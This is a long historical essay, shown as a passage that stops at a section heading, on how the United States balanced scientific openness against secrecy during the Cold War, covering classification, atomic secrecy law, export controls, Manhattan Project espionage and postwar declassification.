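# Cold War precedents for balancing scientific openness and national security, and what they imply for AI

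## What tools did the United States have for keeping science secret?

Between the Second World War and the end of the Cold War, the United States government built up controls on scientific knowledge through statutes, presidential orders, contract terms and informal understandings. These controls affected what scientists could publish, which foreigners they could work with and who could see secret research. Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, notes that before the war only the armed services and the departments of War and State ran classification programmes. The atomic bomb, which came out of physics that had recently been published in open journals, made secrecy a concern for universities and companies too, and rivalry with the Soviet Union sustained that concern for four decades. Officials who wanted tighter control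 pointed to Soviet spying and to the military value of Western technology. Many scientists answered that American research led the world because of open exchange. There is now a similar debate about artificial intelligence, much of which private companies develop.

*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the report of a National Academies panel led by the physicist Dale Corson, has the most useful list of the controls. It describes five that could apply to science in general: classification, export controls, contract terms, voluntary agreements and limits on foreign visitors. It also mentions two special statutes, one on atomic energy and one on patents.

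### Classification and clearances

The government classifies information by formally marking it confidential, secret or top secret, mainly under presidential orders. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces these orders to 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt endorsed markings that the Army and Navy already used. Wartime rules spread the practice through the government in 1942, and an agreement with Britain added the top secret level in 1944. In September 1951, Harry Truman extended the system to civilian agencies in peacetime and based it on "national security", a looser term than the earlier "national defense". Congress and the press were uneasy about the change. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* reports that successive orders from Eisenhower to Carter narrowed the grounds for secrecy, and that critics of Ronald Reagan's April 1982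 order said it reversed the trend.

Under the Reagan order, about 7,000 officials could decide that information should be classified. They could do so only if they expected its disclosure to damage national security and the government owned it, controlled it or had commissioned it. The duty to safeguard secrets therefore fell on federal employees, contractors, licensees and grantees. The order ordinarily did not apply to a professor who worked on her own idea without federal money or access to secrets. It also exempted basic research with no clear relation to national security. Classification was the most severe of the five instruments because it kept information from Americans as well as foreigners.

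Besides classifying documents, the government required a security clearance to see them. A clearance is official permission, granted after a background investigation, and the holder must also need the information for the job. For atomic secrets, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the Federal Bureau of Investigation to report on each person's "character, associations, and loyalty". The new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, then decided on access. Unlike document classification, clearances made a scientist's friends and politics a matter of official inquiry.

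### Restricted Data and secrecy orders

The 1946 act also created Restricted Data, a category covering information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using that material for power. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it, without any official decision. The first draft of the act would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology, but Quist recounts that the line between them proved too hard to draw. Private researchers may lawfully generate Restricted Data, but they may not communicate it to anyone without authorisation, and in principle a physicist without a clearance could lose the right to possess her own notes. The maximum penalty was death, if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it.

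The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the born-secret doctrine but made it easier to release data, because industry needed the information to build power reactors. The Commission could now declassify data if publishing it carried no "undue risk", whereas the earlier law had required that publication have no adverse effect.

The Atomic Energy Commission usually got outsiders to comply by asking. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The government did not sue a private party for refusing until 1979, when it took the magazine *The Progressive* to court. It dropped the case before an appeals court ruled on the doctrine.

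The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 let the government keep private inventors' patent applications secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the patent commissioner shows applications that look sensitive to the defence agencies. If an agency head thinks disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the commissioner must issue a secrecy order, which bars the inventor from disclosing the contents and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, and the commissioner renews it for as long as the agency finds that the national interest requires. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the application and any claim against the government.

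The annual renewal had little effect for most of the Cold War, because orders stayed in force throughout a declared national emergency, and the one Truman proclaimed in December 1950 kept them in force until March 1979. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) counted 3,435 orders in force in the summer of 1951 and 6,149 at the end of 1958. The number stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the next twenty years. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors had filed 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. Most orders covered work that was already secret. Wallerstein reports that about 40 of the 243 new orders in fiscal year 1979 concerned unclassified research.

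### Export controls and COCOM

Export controls on technical data require a licence before anyone shares controlled information with foreigners, even in conversation. The Commerce Department licensed goods and data with both civilian and military uses, under a series of statutes that began with the Export Control Act of 1949. The State Department licensed arms and related data, under regulations dating from 1954. Both sets of rules defined "export" so broadly that it could include letting a foreign visitor inspect a machine or applying one's own technical experience abroad.

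The Commerce and arms export rules, unlike classification, applied to people with no tie to the government, but exemptions meant they did not cover most academic science. The Commerce rules exempted published data, papers at open conferences, ordinary university teaching and scientific information not directly and significantly related to industrial processes. The arms rules exempted little beyond published material. The First Amendment's protection of free speech further limited both sets of rules. In 1978 a federal appeals court confined the arms rules to data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the munitions list, and Justice Department lawyers doubted that the government could lawfully use either set of rules much more widely against scientific speech.

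Universities seem to have rarely applied for licenses. In fiscal year 1981, the Commerce Department processed more than 71,000 applications and denied or returned about 9,000. The State Department processed 35,800, and the National Academies report that its officials guessed five to ten at most came from universities. Some universities may not have applied because they didn't know the rules.

By then, policy was shifting towards controlling knowledge. In 1976 a Defense Department task force under Fred Bucy, president of Texas Instruments, argued that the government should worry less about finished products and more about design and manufacturing skills. The Pentagon adopted the idea in 1977, and Congress wrote it into the 1979 export law. The National Academies treated control of scientific communication as a recent extension of a system made for hardware and sensitive documents. But Daniels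 and Krige, in *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, argue that the movement of information across borders had been a central concern since the 1940s. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Daniels and Krige also cover trade and foreign policy, while the National Academies panel was chiefly concerned with research.

An American licence requirement achieves little if a French or Japanese firm will sell the same machine. The Western allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which began work on 1 January 1950. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes COCOM as having no treaty, no enforcement power and probably no written agreement among its members. The members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods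 with military uses, and made decisions unanimously. Each government applied the lists through its own laws, so firms answered to their national licensing office rather than to COCOM. Sweden and Switzerland did not join, although both could supply some of the listed technology. The embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 149 in March 1976, and members could request exceptions. In 1978 COCOM approved 1,035 exceptions, including 500 for the United States, which had a reputation as the strictest member.

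### Contracts, prepublication review and visas

An agency that funds research can require secrecy in the contract. The requirement binds only the university or company that accepts the money, and constitutional objections are weaker because the recipient has agreed to it. In 1982 the Defense Department was considering such a clause for university research. Researchers would submit their papers to the department, which would have 30 to 60 days to object. If a paper contained sensitive data, the researcher would have to change it or seek an export licence. The clause would have extended the export rules to publication inside the United States, where the government did not then apply them.

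Prepublication review, in which an agency sees a manuscript before or while it goes to the publisher, can also be voluntary. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, began a trial of voluntary review with academic cryptographers in the early 1980s. Authors sent papers to the agency and to a journal at the same time, and the agency could request changes but not require them. The agency had seen about 50 papers by the time the National Academies reported. The arrangement filled a gap in the government's compulsory powers. Outside atomic energy, the government had almost no lawful way to stop a researcher from publishing in the United States if the researcher took no federal money, used no classified material and applied for no patent.

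The United States had much wider powers over foreigners. Consular officers could refuse a visa on security grounds, and courts hardly ever interfered. Under immigration laws of 1950 and 1952, many distinguished European scientists were refused visas or received them only after the conference they had planned to attend. By 1982 officials seldom used visas to protect technology, partly because they knew too little about the applicants. The Committee on Exchanges (COMEX), through which the intelligence agencies advised the State Department, separately checked visitors from communist countries on exchange programmes. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel to the Panel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) describes its work, drawing on secret briefings. COMEX formally reviewed about 7 percent of the programmes it screened and judged about a third of those to pose significant problems. It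 usually proposed a change of programme or itinerary, and the visit went ahead.

### What a rival wants, and how a leak does harm

How much any of these tools could achieve depended on the kind of information the other side wanted. The National Academies distinguished four kinds. The first is scientific theory, which travels in papers and lectures. The second is knowledge of activities and progress in a field, such as the news that a laboratory has made a difficult method work, and it travels the same way. The third is built into equipment, which has to be shipped. The fourth is know-how, the practical skill of making something work, which scientists learn by taking part and seldom put into papers.

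Testimony about a Navy paint shows why the differences matter. In the Second World War, a copper-based coating kept hulls so clean that ships could stay at sea for 18 months, up from six. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, a Navy patent lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to analyse and copy it in a reasonable time, but that the patent application contained "the complete story". A secrecy order could protect that document, but not what a visitor would learn by spending a year mixing the paint. In 1982, the intelligence agencies worried most about this kind of hands-on learning during long research stays.

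A successful theft does not by itself change the military balance. The panel divided the process into four steps: a rival tries to obtain information, the information reaches the rival's country, engineers there absorb it into their own technology, and the country's military becomes stronger as a result. For example, American intelligence could list hundreds of chip-making machines that the Soviet Union had bought and received, but the list did not show whether Soviet factories ran them well or whether they made Soviet missiles more accurate.

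This chain can be used to judge every episode from the atomic spies onwards, though the evidence is usually weaker for its later steps. In 1982 there was plenty of evidence of Soviet attempts and good documentation of some transfers, none of which had involved open scientific communication. On absorption, Deutch and colleagues had seen "no meaningful intelligence data" about how well the Soviet system put the huge amount of foreign material it acquired to military use. Evidence of military gains was mostly fragmentary. To do better, an analyst would have to trace information from its American source into a particular weapon, and do this often enough to generalise, when the main witnesses were in Moscow. A lack of proven damage is therefore weak evidence that no damage occurred, but a count of stolen documents or suspicious visitors does not establish that any did.

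The chain leaves out two things that also matter when judging secrecy. The first is rediscovery, when a rival finds the same result through its own work. If rediscovery was a year away, a leak shortened lead time, the period when one side has a capability the other lacks, by at most about a year. The second is the harm the controls themselves did to American research and industry.

### Timeline, 1939 to 1989

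Most of these dates come from Wallerstein and Quist.

- 1939: The physicist Leo Szilard urges colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission.
- 1940: American scientists set up their own committee to review fission papers before publication.
- 1942: The Army takes over the atomic bomb project.
- 1945: The government publishes an official account of how it built the bomb.
- 1946: The Atomic Energy Act creates Restricted Data.
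- 1949: Congress passes the Export Control Act, and the Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- 1950: COCOM starts work; Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, confesses to spying for the Soviet Union.
- 1951: Truman extends classification to civilian agencies.
- 1954: The Atomic Energy Commission revokes the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory.
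- 1956: The Eisenhower administration accepts advice against special loyalty tests for unclassified research.
- 1958: Washington and Moscow declassify parts of their fusion research.
- 1959: The American and Soviet academies of sciences agree to exchange scientists.
- 1972: The two countries begin a series of eleven agreements on science and technology.
- 1976: The Bucy task force recommends controls on know-how.
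- 1979: The government wins an injunction against *The Progressive*, then drops the case.
- 1980: The State Department refuses visas to eight Soviet scientists for a fusion conference.
- 1981: A study group of academics and officials recommends voluntary review of cryptography papers.
- 1982: Authors withdraw more than 150 of 626 papers from a San Diego optics meeting after the Defense Department objects; the Corson panel reports.
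- 1985: Reagan issues a directive on fundamental research.
- 1989: Australia joins COCOM, the latest country to do so in Mastanduno's account.

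## How well did the Manhattan Project keep its secrets?

Physicists tried to keep fission research secret before the government did, although they had no legal power to enforce silence. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, originated the effort. He had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles from one nucleus set off reactions in others. He patented his ideas, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed in 1935 that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another (Weart 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). Leading British physicists thought that his reaction wouldn't work and that secrecy was foreign to science.

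The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made secrecy an urgent question. A chain reaction in uranium would be possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted that it would, and when Szilard suggested secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, to warn him that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March 1939 Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. Fermi disliked holding back their papers but agreed to go along with the majority.

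On 31 March Szilard's allies cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Prominent British physicists and the other American group working on the problem promised support.

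Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would honour a pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought papers passing among four countries would reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken news report had led him to think Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began to support uranium research. The published paper had helped to start Germany's programme, though it is hard to say how long secrecy would have delayed it. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this experiment, but they got their results at almost the same time.

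Szilard kept trying to limit publication. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and in May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold one predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Then in June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection, published the first step of Turner's process. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review committee under the National Research Council. Journal editors sent him papers on fission, and his committee circulated them by post and held back the sensitive ones. Breit promised authors eventual publication with the original date and a note of thanks. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

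Publication stopped too late to hide the basic physics. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018), the historian says that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. By 1941 their estimate was 10 kilograms.

The lack of published research was itself a clue to secret work. *Time* reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was not secret. Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing nuclear physics, rightly concluded that a secret project existed, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in *The New York Review of Books* in 1995, thought it unclear whether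 the letter alone would have made a difference, because Soviet spies were also reporting on the British and German projects.

### Did secrecy mislead Germany about graphite?

The best case for the physicists' censorship rests on one measurement they withheld. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei, and the moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself. The leading candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns (a unit for the likelihood that a nucleus captures a neutron), which was low enough to make graphite promising. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked Fermi to keep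 the figure secret.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen ran a test similar to Fermi's in Heidelberg and measured graphite's neutron absorption at 7.5 millibarns. This was only slightly below 7.8, the limit above which a colleague had calculated that a chain reaction would fail, and Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German programme turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

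In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the wartime reports using modern values and found instead that Bothe's graphite, the purest that German industry made in quantity, really did absorb too many neutrons. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, which captures neutrons very strongly. Its corrected absorption was 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite in the first American reactor and about 3.2 for pure carbon.

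The Americans nearly gave up on graphite as well. Within two weeks of Bothe's test, Fermi burned a sample to measure the impurities in its ash. Like Bothe, he found less than half the absorption he expected, because boron escapes during burning. Szilard wrote that February that other moderators looked more promising. But in the winter of 1941–42, physicists visited a company that made graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. After further purification, this graphite allowed Fermi to start the first reactor in December 1942.

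Germany had no such coke. Its best graphite maker had used petroleum coke from America, but imports ended in January 1940, three months before Fermi and Anderson made their measurement. When the German Army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew that boron had contaminated Bothe's sample but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The steel industry was also short of coke. If Fermi had published, German physicists might have looked for purer carbon a year earlier, but they would have had little to make it from. A former student of Bothe calculated in 1980 that a reactor could have run on the German graphite, though Park and colleagues think it would have had to be impractically large.

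Even with a reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports historian Mark Walker's view that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists did not expect nuclear weapons in time for the war. Withholding the measurement therefore probably achieved little. It also kept useful information from Britain, where physicists continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

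### Compartmentalisation and its costs

German secrecy may have misled Bothe more than American secrecy did. The German Army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported that the graphite contained boron, but Bothe apparently never learned of this directly. Park and colleagues estimate that with Hanle's result and a better value for how carbon scatters neutrons, Bothe could have put carbon's absorption at 5.0 millibarns, close to the 4.9 the Manhattan Project used.

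General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, compartmentalised the work so that people learned only what their own jobs required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where huge plants separated the explosive form of uranium, senior staff knew what they were separating but not how a bomb worked. Most workers did not know what the plants were separating.

The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* how the Army's policy of keeping Los Alamos information in one place nearly caused a disaster. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring its enriched uranium, so Emilio Segrè, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, insisted on going there. The Army at first refused because of the policy. When Segrè did visit, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution, and they told him they would handle the purified material the same way.

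The Army had worked out how much purified uranium a bomb needed and assumed the plant would never hold that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, so a far smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation. Feynman inspected the plant and found further dangers, such as boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. It was simple to fix these problems by adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and spacing the boxes apart. An officer told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, had told Feynman to make sure the staff really understood.

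Feynman told this story from memory decades later and may have embellished it. But the danger he described was real. People who do not know that a material can start a chain reaction have no reason to notice when they are storing too much of it together.

Compartmentalisation was also weakest at Los Alamos, where the spies did the most harm. The Army concentrated the design work there, so a physicist at the laboratory could learn a great deal about the whole weapon. Security was intrusive but not thorough. Censors argued with Feynman over his wife's letters, while secret papers sat in wooden cabinets that anyone could empty by tilting them backwards. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces listened to telephone calls and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos.

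### What the spies passed on, and how investigators found them

The first major leak came from Britain. In July 1941, the British government's MAUD Committee reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. A Soviet agent, almost certainly the British official John Cairncross, had passed the report to Moscow by October, the month President Roosevelt heard its conclusions. John Earl Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, told the Nuclear Museum that Soviet officers in America failed for several years to recruit the scientists Moscow had named. Britain was the Soviets' main source on the Manhattan Project for a couple of years.

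The Soviets then gained a source inside Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, become a physicist there and joined the British team at the laboratory in 1944. He reported that plutonium nuclei often split spontaneously. This rules out the simplest bomb design, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another, so a plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which explosives around the core squeeze it from all sides. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, he added American production rates for uranium-235 and plutonium in September, and Lavrenti Beria, the Soviet security chief who ran the bomb project, received a detailed plan of the weapon in October.

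Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist who decided to spy at 19, also described implosion. David Greenglass, an Army machinist there, provided rough sketches of laboratory experiments. Their reports contained less than Fuchs's, but Moscow could check his against them, which mattered because the Soviet security chief suspected a trap. George Koval, who worked at Oak Ridge, had access to information on the polonium used to trigger the bomb, and his spying became public only in 2007. In 2019 The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* reported that historians had identified another, Oscar Seborer. The list may still be incomplete, since names were emerging more than seventy years later.

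In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that led investigators to Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the project in Canada. The Los Alamos spies stayed hidden until American and British codebreakers deciphered wartime Soviet telegrams, in an effort known as Venona. The decrypts led to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. His confession led to his courier, Harry Gold; Gold identified Greenglass, and Greenglass identified his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

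Hall escaped prosecution for giving away atomic secrets, although the Federal Bureau of Investigation had a good idea by the 1950s of what he had done. Gold had not been his courier and so could not testify against him. The government kept the Venona codebreaking project classified until 1995, so prosecutors could not use it in court (Pruitt, 2021), and this secrecy helped to protect Hall.

### How Soviet scientists used the material

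There is good evidence in this case for the first three of the four steps by which a leak does harm: the attempt, the transfer and the absorption into Soviet work. Russian archives have released Igor Kurchatov's written assessments of the intelligence and the translation of the MAUD report he received in late 1942. Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

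Moscow took no action on the MAUD report for almost a year, partly because German armies were approaching the city and partly because Beria suspected disinformation. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the project had perhaps 1,000 people in early 1945, and that Kurchatov and Beria were then asking for only about 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima.

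Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he suggested promising lines of research in meetings, and the physicists then investigated them independently, which gave him a reputation for remarkable intuition. Khariton, who led the bomb's design, saw some of the intelligence but could not assume it was reliable, so his team checked everything in Fuchs's description. Under pressure to finish quickly, he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American plutonium design for their first bomb.

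Checking the spies' intelligence required skilled physicists, and the Soviet Union had trained many in the 1920s and 1930s. Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. Wellerstein similarly argues that the spies gave the Soviet designers a fairly complete account of implosion, but that the designers repeated the work themselves.

### How much time did espionage save?

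The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly on the weapon. It is harder to say when the test would have taken place without the spies.

American forecasts are a poor guide. Steury (2005) reports in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that in October 1946 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it thought mid-1953 most probable and mid-1950 the earliest possible date, and it repeated that forecast five days before the Soviet test. The test came almost four years before the CIA's most probable date, but two years after Kurchatov's original target of 1947.

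Much of the CIA's error came from relying on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium ore. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only three to five tons of such calcium a year. Factories used it to make uranium metal, so the shipments implied that Soviet plants could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts still trusted the surveys. They also believed that the ore shortage would cancel out any advantage from espionage, so the difference between the forecast and the test cannot measure what the spies contributed.

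Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are poorly supported. The Federation of American Scientists says about two years "according to some estimates", without identifying them, and some popular accounts suggest several years. Wellerstein considers the saving very hard to quantify because Soviet scientists redid the work. Peierls points out that the Soviet crash programme took about four years, roughly as long as the Manhattan Project, in a country devastated by the war. But Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb would work, and they could also use public information, including the American government's own account of the Manhattan Project.

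The strongest reason to think that espionage saved less than two years is that a shortage of bomb material delayed the Soviet project. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. They found large deposits in eastern Germany in 1946, and mining there eventually employed about 200,000 people. Khariton also helped find 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov said saved a year on the first experimental reactor, started in December 1946. The reactor that made plutonium for the bomb did not start until June 1948, almost three years after Beria received the American design, and the project had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

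The stolen design saved the Soviets time only if they would otherwise have finished their own design after the plutonium was ready. Los Alamos went from opening to a successful test in a little over two years. The Soviet weapons laboratory opened in spring 1946, so at the American pace it would have had a working design by the middle of 1948, about when the plutonium reactor started. Poorer equipment and wartime losses would probably have made it slower. The intelligence also revealed the problem with plutonium early and gave Kurchatov a proven route to follow, although his engineers had to solve most of the production problems themselves. This evidence is consistent with a saving of anywhere from a few months to two years.

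Whether secrecy succeeded also depends on what people expected of it. Wellerstein explains that generals like Groves knew other countries could eventually build a bomb, and hoped secrecy would make it slower and more expensive for a rival to do so. They thought industrial know-how would take a lot of work to reinvent, and they were largely right about the production plants.

Some of the project's scientists doubted that delay would bring safety. In June 1945 seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning. Their report, which Eugene Rabinowitch largely wrote, predicted that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret indefinitely and that an arms race would follow. As an alternative to a public demonstration, it suggested hiding the bomb's existence for as long as possible to gain a lead of several years. The government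 rejected the advice, and project officials censored parts of the report before its release in 1946.

The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb could work, and Steury calls the advantage this gave the Soviet project "incalculable". Two weeks after the bombing, on 20 August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee to build one as fast as possible.

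## How was atomic science released after 1945?

Within a week of bombing Hiroshima, the American government published a book about how it had made the bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote the book, which soon became known as the Smyth report. By the end of the 1950s, officials had also released the basic science of atomic energy, the technology of civilian reactors and research on fusion power.

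### Why Groves published the Smyth report

General Groves commissioned the Smyth Report in April 1944, more than a year before the first atomic test. He expected intense public curiosity once the Army used the bomb. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI), officials thought that releasing some information would make the rest easier to protect. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, at first could not see why anyone would publish such a document. He later agreed that publishing it might be necessary to keep the essential facts secret.

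Smyth also wanted to inform voters. He wrote in his preface that citizens were ultimately responsible for national policy and could not judge it wisely without the facts. Few could follow the physics, so he addressed the scientists and engineers who could explain it. Scientists could freely repeat anything in the book, but Groves told readers in the foreword not to ask for more. He warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained further information without authorisation faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. In its review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the Federation of American Scientists highlights his point that officials used such releases to help keep everything else secret.

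Smyth and Richard Tolman, a Caltech scientist who advised Groves, drew up rules for what the report could contain, which Quist reproduces. Each item had to be important for understanding the project or truly useful to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- Competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it.
- It had no real bearing on bomb production.
- Fifteen scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

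Quist reads the rules as requiring an item to meet the first condition and one of the other two, but the original text joins the conditions with "or". The college laboratory condition tested whether others could rediscover the information.

Smyth's report left out the construction of the bomb, most of the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Groves thought that outsiders would find this work extremely hard to do without materials they could not get. The report did reveal which methods of producing bomb material had worked, because Groves believed that people could easily learn this from newspapers. Critics objected that a rival most needed to know which methods worked and would discover the details along the way. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called the report "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked on the French nuclear programme,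 agreed with the critics that knowing which approaches would succeed was invaluable, but he still thought publication wise because complete silence would have led to leaks.

### What Soviet readers learned from it

Soviet typesetters had a Russian translation of the Smyth Report ready by mid-November 1945, and a state publisher printed about 30,000 copies in January 1946. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read one in a labour camp. Scientists and engineers on the Soviet bomb project consulted the report when they ran into difficulties. It was probably most useful to them because they could all read it, unlike the spies' reports.

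The Russian edition also contained a sentence that American officials had tried to withdraw. The sentence appeared in the Army's first printing, in August 1945, and disclosed that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly prevented the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, from operating. Poisoning occurs when some products of fission absorb neutrons, which can stop a chain reaction. Groves had considered the effect a borderline secret, and the sentence did not appear in the edition that Princeton University Press published in September.

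In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the versions. The Soviet translators had worked mainly from the Princeton edition but reproduced word for word the sentence missing from it. They had evidently compared the two American texts closely, and could infer from the deletion that poisoning mattered. Kramish concluded that the secret was out. His comparison does not show whether the deletion helped Soviet engineers. They could already learn from the original sentence that the problem was serious, and the British edition of 1945 apparently still included it.

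### The Tolman committee's rules

The Smyth report covered only a small part of the wartime research. Project scientists wanted to publish more, and contractors wanted the Army to release their reports. In November 1945, Groves asked Tolman and six other senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, to propose a policy. They sent him their first report about two weeks later.

John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later helped run the declassification system, published long extracts from the committee's report in 1950. The committee did not believe that concealing science could strengthen national security in the long term. It saw good reasons for tight control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought such control would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty. The right amount of secrecy therefore depended on how soon war was likely, which scientists could predict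 no better than anyone else.

The committee favoured releasing information that would advance science or technology, including military technology, or that outsiders already knew or could easily work out. It opposed releasing information that would harm military security, the American position in international talks or the government's patents. Members considered another reason for release, that some information "cannot be kept secret", but decided it was not a proper one. They then sorted the project's work into three classes.

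| Class | What it covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I: release immediately | Basic science with little direct use in production or weapons | Fluorine chemistry, elementary reactor theory, most medical research |
| II: release as international conditions allow | Knowledge of long-term national value that also bears directly on production or weapons | Nuclear properties of certain isotopes, theories of weapon efficiency |
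| III: keep until the threat of atomic war falls | Knowledge of immediate military use, and figures on output and stocks | Weapon design, production data, stockpiles |

President Truman approved the policy, and the first declassification guide appeared on 30 March 1946. The guide was secret, and reviewers received only the parts for their own fields because the whole document gave an overall picture of the project. The Army blocked anything the guide did not specifically allow, until project scientists complained that this left no room for judgment.

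The reviewers had cleared about 500 documents by the end of 1946, which many outside scientists dismissed as insignificant, according to OSTI. The Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, and that year its reviewers recommended releasing more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,200 documents they examined. In 1948 the Commission began letting laboratory directors release papers in certain fields without central review. Sixty percent of the 1,250 papers released in 1949 went out this way. Manley saw this policy as the first official recognition that research related to atomic energy could be "born declassified".

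Articles for the public were harder to get approved. Manley described the reviews that an article on atomic weapons might go through if a project employee wrote it, even without using any secrets. Ten offices and divisions of the Commission could comment, followed by the commissioners, a congressional committee, the Defense and State departments, and finally the president. Manley invented the example but insisted that the procedure was real.

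Some secrecy protected the Commission itself. Quist cites a 1995 federal inquiry that found Commission officials in 1947 and 1948 kept records of human radiation experiments classified, partly because they feared lawsuits and embarrassment. Neither concern was among the Tolman committee's reasons for secrecy.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the break with Britain

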